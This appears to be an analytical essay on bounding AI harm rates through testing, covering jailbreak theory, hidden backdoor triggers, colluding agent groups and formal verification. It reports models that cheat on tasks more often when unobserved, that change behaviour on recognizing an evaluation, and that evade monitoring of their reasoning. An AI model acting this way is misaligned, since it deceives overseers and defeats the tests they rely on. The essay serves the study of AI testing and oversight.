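A ratio bound of $k$ does not constrain the probability of harm if the reference does harm with probability $1/k$ or more. For example, if $k=100$ and the reference does harm 2 percent of the time, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 2, which has no effect because probabilities never exceed 1.

Jailbreaks can cause this problem for consensus sampling. An attacker who secretly trains models to misbehave on a trigger phrase must corrupt more than $n-s$ of them, since otherwise at least $s$ safe models remain. But some jailbreaks work on many models, regardless of who trained them. On such a prompt there may be fewer than $s$ safe models, and the algorithm can return harmful text that the models agree on. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect consensus sampling to be more useful against planted triggers than against jailbreaks.

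Testing the reference can take more work than testing the deployed system. To show through its reference that a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ does harm at most once in 10,000 runs, the developer must show that the reference does harm at most once in a million. By the rule of three, that takes about 3 million runs without harm, compared with 30,000 for testing the quantilizer directly. The extra work may still be worthwhile because the result covers any scoring rule, while a direct test must be repeated whenever the developer changes the score. The developer saves much more work if the reference is safe for a reason that needs no testing, as in the copyright example.

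### Ten choices in a row

An agent makes many choices, and their ratio bounds multiply, as token probabilities do along an output. If each of $m$ steps has a ratio bound of $k$, the whole sequence has a bound of $k^m$, which is $10^{20}$ for ten steps with $k=100$. Even if the reference does harm in only one sequence in a million, the inequality's upper bound on the agent's harm probability is $10^{14}$, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1.

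The agent can reach this factor. Suppose harm requires ten unusual actions in a row, such as the steps of a break-in, and the reference takes each with probability 0.01. The reference then completes the sequence with probability $10^{-20}$. An agent with a ratio bound of 100 at each step may take all ten actions with certainty, and so do harm every time.

The bound grows much more slowly with the number of steps if any harm must come from a single step. If the reference has at most a one-in-a-million chance of harm at each step, whatever happened before, an agent with $k=100$ does harm within ten steps with probability at most $10\times100/1{,}000{,}000$, or one in 1,000. To rely on this bound, the developer would need to know that no series of individually harmless actions can add up to harm.

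The bounds also multiply within a single reply when a rule acts on each token. Top-p truncation with $p=0.95$ can raise a token's probability by a factor of up to $1/0.95$ relative to the untruncated model, so the bound for a 200-token reply is a factor of about 28,500. Consensus sampling works on complete outputs, but repeated use weakens its guarantee too. Kalai and colleagues show that a malicious model can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per response, where $R$ is the number of sampling rounds. With three rounds this is 2 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out leaking a 67-bit card number over 34 responses.

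A developer can limit the total by applying the rule once to the whole plan. A quantilizer that ranks complete ten-step plans and picks from the best 1 percent has a ratio bound of 100 for the entire sequence. However, each step can then depart much less from the reference.

| Steps | Total ratio bound if each step has k = 100 | Average factor per step if the whole plan has k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
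| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1.6 |

An agent that responds to events can't settle its actions in advance. It would have to rank complete strategies, each with a response to everything that might happen, and the number of strategies grows far faster than the number of plans.

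## From a bound on tests to a claim about deployment

Suppose a developer runs a model 3 million times, each time on a fresh prompt, and the judge labels no output harmful. By the rule of three, the harm rate under the test conditions is at most one in a million, with an error chance of 5 percent. To claim the same about deployment, the developer needs four premises:

1. The test prompts are a random sample of the prompts that the deployed model will receive.
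2. The model gives each prompt the same output distribution in deployment as in the test.
3. The test runs are independent of each other.
4. The judge catches every harmful output.

If all four premises are true, the claim follows. The developer can measure how often the judge misses harms and correct for it, at least for harms that resemble the labeled examples. The premises about prompts, behavior and independence are harder to check because they depend partly on what happens after release.

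Small errors in these premises can matter more than the size of the test. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that testing and deployment give to any set of prompt-and-output pairs, which statisticians call the total variation distance. The harmful pairs are one such set, so

$$\text{deployed harm rate}\le\frac{3}{n}+d$$

If one deployment prompt in 1,000 is of a kind that the test lacked, and nothing else differs, $d$ is 0.001 and the bound after 3 million clean runs is 0.001001. After 3,000 clean runs it would be 0.002, so the other 2,997,000 runs only halve the bound. These bounds are for the worst case, in which every prompt of the new kind leads to harm, but a developer who has never tested such prompts can't rule that out.

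### Prompts that users and attackers choose

If no prompt is more than $k$ times as common in deployment as in the test, the harm rate rises by at most a factor of $k$, by the same inequality that makes a ratio bound useful. For example, doubling the share of medical questions can at most double the harm rate. But the inequality gives no bound for prompts that the test never produces, which are the ones attackers look for.

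Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect that harmful prompts exist. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as politeness, and describes a model by its average score. It treats the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved source of text, $P_-$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$:

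$$P(s)=\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)$$

Safety training makes the weight $\alpha$ small, but a prompt can change the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues the prompt $s$ as the ill-behaved source would are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that the ill-behaved source is much more likely to write therefore raises these odds. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence from that source raises the logarithm of the ratio by more than $\beta$ on average. Their main theorem is that some prompt of about

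$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\kappa+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\kappa$. Here $\gamma$ is a negative number that the ill-behaved source's average score never exceeds, and $\kappa$ is a margin that the attacker can make as small as desired.

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a billion and $\beta$ is 5. Each sentence typically multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148, so five sentences multiply them by 72 billion, raising them from one in a billion to 72 to 1. If the model behaved badly only once in a billion replies to ordinary prompts, a test of 3 million such replies would have a 99.7 percent chance of finding no bad behavior.

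Nobody can extract the ill-behaved source from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the theory with a substitute, a copy of Llama 2 13B that they trained to express disagreeable views. Prompts written by this copy made the ordinary chat version behave badly after a few sentences. A protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. In theory, returning the best of $N$ replies adds only $\ln N/\beta$ sentences to the attack, or about 1.4 for the best of 1,000 when $\beta$ is 5.

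In the experiments, $\beta$ was also about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without safety training, which suggests that safety training may lower $\alpha$ while raising $\beta$. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, but it would matter for testing. Suppose training lowers $\alpha$ from one in 1,000 to one in a billion and raises $\beta$ from 2 to 10. Tests on ordinary prompts would show a millionfold improvement, yet the prompt needed for even odds would shrink from 3.5 sentences to 2.1.

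According to the paper's summary, a prompt can trigger any behavior that has a nonzero probability, but the theorem also requires that the ill-behaved source stay ill-behaved after every prompt and remain distinguishable from the well-behaved one however long the text becomes. A sampler that makes each sentence harmful with probability one in a million, whatever came before, can produce harm, but no prompt can make that harm more likely. Real models, unlike this sampler, respond strongly to context, but how closely they resemble the assumed mixture is an empirical question. The theorem also covers only the next sentence and assumes that every sentence has a true score.

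Limiting prompt length doesn't rule out attacks. If the limit is below the prompt length in the theorem, the theorem no longer guarantees that an attack exists within the limit, but a shorter attack may still work.

One reply is to take test prompts from real use. OpenAI does this by taking the beginning of users' conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next response. Its studies used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and tracked 20 kinds of undesired behavior. In the study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time for behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release. The figure for a set of deliberately challenging prompts was 54 percent.

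The 1.3 million conversations came from several releases. Even if they had all tested the same model, finding no case of a behavior would only bound its rate at about 2.3 in a million. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and someone who plans to misuse a model has a reason to refuse. Replayed conversations also cannot include attacks that people invent after the new model's release.

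After release, developers can re-estimate the harm rate from current use and expand access in stages. If $n$ conversations have produced no harm, and the next $n$ come from the same distribution, the bound of $3/n$ limits the expected number of harms among them to three. A developer can double the number of conversations at each stage without raising that limit, although a guarantee that covers several stages needs a smaller chance of error at each one. This works well for harms that the developer can detect and repair, but it is a bad way to learn about a harm that must never happen. A month without harm is also weak evidence about the effect of a jailbreak that someone publishes the month after.

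### Models that recognize a test

The deployed sampler may differ from the tested one because the developer has changed the temperature, the tools or the weights. If the sampler is unchanged, any difference in behavior must come from the text around the request, because identical text gives the same output distribution, apart from rounding effects. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that look designed to test something.

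Developers now report how often this happens. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the model's rates of test recognition "significant, and not always verbalized", meaning that the model doesn't always mention the recognition in its written reasoning. For a later model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic searched the model's internal activations for cases where recognition affected a particular choice. It found strong evidence of this in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema objects that the system card gives little information about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is, or by how much.

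Many people expect models to behave better when they recognize a test, and some evidence supports this. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal activations associated with test recognition. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions and misuse, though other results changed little. Ordinary use may therefore be riskier than the tests suggested. But suspicion may also help the model identify misuse. If so, it would help in ordinary use too, and suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is.

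peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work. If they hold, a test that revealed its purpose would underestimate this kind of cheating by a factor of almost five.

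A test can also underestimate how well a model behaves in deployment. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to safety-relevant warnings in a test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and the real cases came from anonymized logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

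This is probably because the models often misidentified the purpose of the test. When a model's reasoning described the aim as respecting warnings, the model succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When the reasoning described the aim as resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, it succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right aim raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models are too few to show how general the effect is.

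A tester might try to discard the runs in which recognition affected the model's choices. If 43 percent of the harmless runs were of this kind, discarding them would raise the bound only from $3/n$ to about $5.3/n$. But the remaining runs would not be a random sample. They would probably contain fewer of the dramatic situations that make a test obvious, and harm may be most likely in those situations. The tester would also have to be able to detect which runs to discard. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its newer model showed more signs of test recognition than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

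The more promising reply is to make tests resemble deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI recommended that tests match real tasks in kind and length, and it built some from actual incidents with a long-running agent. Improving the agent's results on these tests also made it safer in deployment. However, realistic tests can become less convincing over time, because a later model may detect flaws that an earlier one missed. Infobae reports that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that even a replayed conversation is a test.

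A flawed test can still be useful for comparing models. *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better results in the warning test tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use the test to choose the safer of two models, even though the failure rates it measures would be poor estimates of the rates in deployment.

### Triggers that random tests cannot find

Behavior can also depend on a detail that only an attacker knows. Suppose someone with access to the training process makes a model do harm whenever the prompt contains a secret string of 128 random bits, and behave well otherwise. A tester who tried a billion random strings per second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in 800 billion of finding the right one.

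When a test of this model finds no harm, the resulting bound is correct. The harm rate on ordinary prompts is close to zero and stays there as long as nobody uses the string. But an average over ordinary prompts can't limit the harm probability on the attacker's prompt, which is 1.

Inspecting the weights may not help either, because the attacker can store the output of a one-way function of the string instead of the string itself. That output is enough to recognize the string, but nobody can feasibly work backward from it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of idea to prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can add a backdoor that no feasible series of test inputs will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has all the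 weights. These results concern classifiers, not chatbots, and they don't show that anyone has put such a backdoor into a deployed system.

The best defenses don't require finding the trigger. A filter can block a harmful output whatever caused it, if the judge recognizes the harm. A second program can reword each prompt before the model receives it, which would remove a trigger that depends on exact wording, but not one such as a date or a topic. Consensus sampling helps if the attacker has compromised only a few of the models.

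A trigger can exist without an attacker. Melo and colleagues note that a large enough model could in theory learn to pursue the desired objective during training and a different one in deployment. Any reliable difference between training and deployment could then act as the trigger, including one that no developer has thought of.

### Copies that fail together

Large groups of people, or of varied machines, rarely all make the same mistake at once. Copies of one model share all its faults, and agents that can communicate may also influence each other. Suppose a developer runs 1,200 agents in a security test, and 700 of them join an attack on an outside company. If the agents had been messaging each other about the attack, it would make little sense to count them as 1,200 separate trials, even though the count alone is consistent with each agent having an independent 58 percent chance of joining.

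Counting agents in the same group as independent runs can make a bound far too low. Suppose agents work in groups of 1,000, and in one group out of 100 an attack starts and everyone joins. The harm rate per agent is then 1 percent. A tester who runs three groups has a 97 percent chance of finding no harm. If the tester treats this as 3,000 independent runs, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.1 percent, ten times below the true rate. The tester has only three independent runs, which give a bound of 63 percent.

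The solution is to treat each group as one run. About 300 groups without a failure would bound the share of failing groups at 1 percent, but at 1,000 agents per group, that takes 300,000 agents. Testing agents one at a time takes far fewer, though it would find nothing if attacks only start in groups. Developers can also try to keep deployed agents apart so that separate tests describe them better, but the safety claim then also assumes that the agents stay apart.

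Dependence between failures matters even when the estimated harm rate is correct. With a million agents and a harm rate of one in a million, the expected number of harms is one. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten is about one in 100 million. If either all the agents fail or none do, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a million failures at once. The harm rate is the same in both cases, so a developer of a widely used system also needs to estimate how many agents could fail at once.

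A single agent's actions raise the same problem of choosing what to count. In its July 2026 recommendations, OpenAI adds that developers must consider where a sequence of actions is leading, as well as whether each action is allowed. Amer and colleagues exclude from their analysis attacks that combine several permitted outputs. If a judge examines outputs one at a time, the bound for each may be correct even when a user combines ten of them into something dangerous.

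### Bounds, proofs and tolerated error

Some researchers want guarantees that don't depend on a sample of test runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof can establish a probabilistic bound, for example that harm occurs at most once in a million hours of operation. The verifier obtains this bound by reasoning about the whole world model instead of sampling from it.

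This would answer several of the objections to testing, because a proof that covers every possible input also covers attackers' prompts, secret triggers and inputs that look like tests. But there is still a distance $d$, now between the world model and the world. Suppose a verifier proves that a pharmacy robot gives a dangerous dose at most once in a billion prescriptions, but the world model leaves out mislabeled bottles, which lead to a dangerous dose once in 100,000. The true rate is then about 10,000 times higher than the bound, even though the proof is correct.

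Defenders of the approach can reply that people can inspect a written world model. A pharmacist could notice the missing bottles, whereas a clean test result doesn't show what the test left out. This is an advantage where the surroundings are simple enough to describe, as with a machine that performs a few physical operations. For a general chatbot, the world model would have to predict what people do with the text they read, and the specification would have to define harm to them mathematically. Testing requires neither, which is a strong reason to keep using it for chatbots even though its conclusions are weaker.

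Melo and colleagues argue for building safety into a system's architecture. Their example is an image classifier that should output the probability that a picture contains a cat. Training alone doesn't ensure that this output is between 0 and 1, but a final function that maps every number into that range ensures it for every picture, without any testing. Similarly, a developer could start from operations that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

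This is better than a statistical bound whenever it is available, but it requires a property that someone can define exactly. For harmful text, the proposal to filter every output through a judge guarantees only that the judge has accepted every output users receive. How many of those outputs are harmful depends on the judge's errors, which the developer has to estimate by sampling. That raises the same questions about which prompts the sample represents.

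Amer and colleagues accept an error rate stated for a given use and attacker. They want developers to separate what they have proved from what they have measured, monitor the system after release, and say who has the authority to change or suspend it. They also count wrongly blocked outputs as possible harms, since a filter may withhold a warning or remedy that someone needs.

A claim about deployment should address attackers separately, because an average can hide how often attacks succeed. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least the product of three quantities: the share of uses that come from attackers, their success rate, and the loss from each success. This holds whatever the system's average error in ordinary use. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, one in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and 20 percent of attacks succeed. The attacks then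 produce 20 harmful outputs a day, which adds only 2 in a million to the overall harm rate.

A developer can estimate attackers' success rate by treating each attacker, rather than each prompt, as a trial. For example, the developer could hire teams at random from a pool of security specialists and give each team a week and 10,000 queries. If 59 teams work separately and all fail, then with 95 percent confidence at most 5 percent of the pool's teams would succeed under those conditions. Unlike a test with a fixed set of prompts, this accounts for attackers who search for prompts and adapt to refusals. It doesn't cover attackers with more time, better methods or a secret string. It also can't support a bound of one in a million, because each trial takes a team a week.
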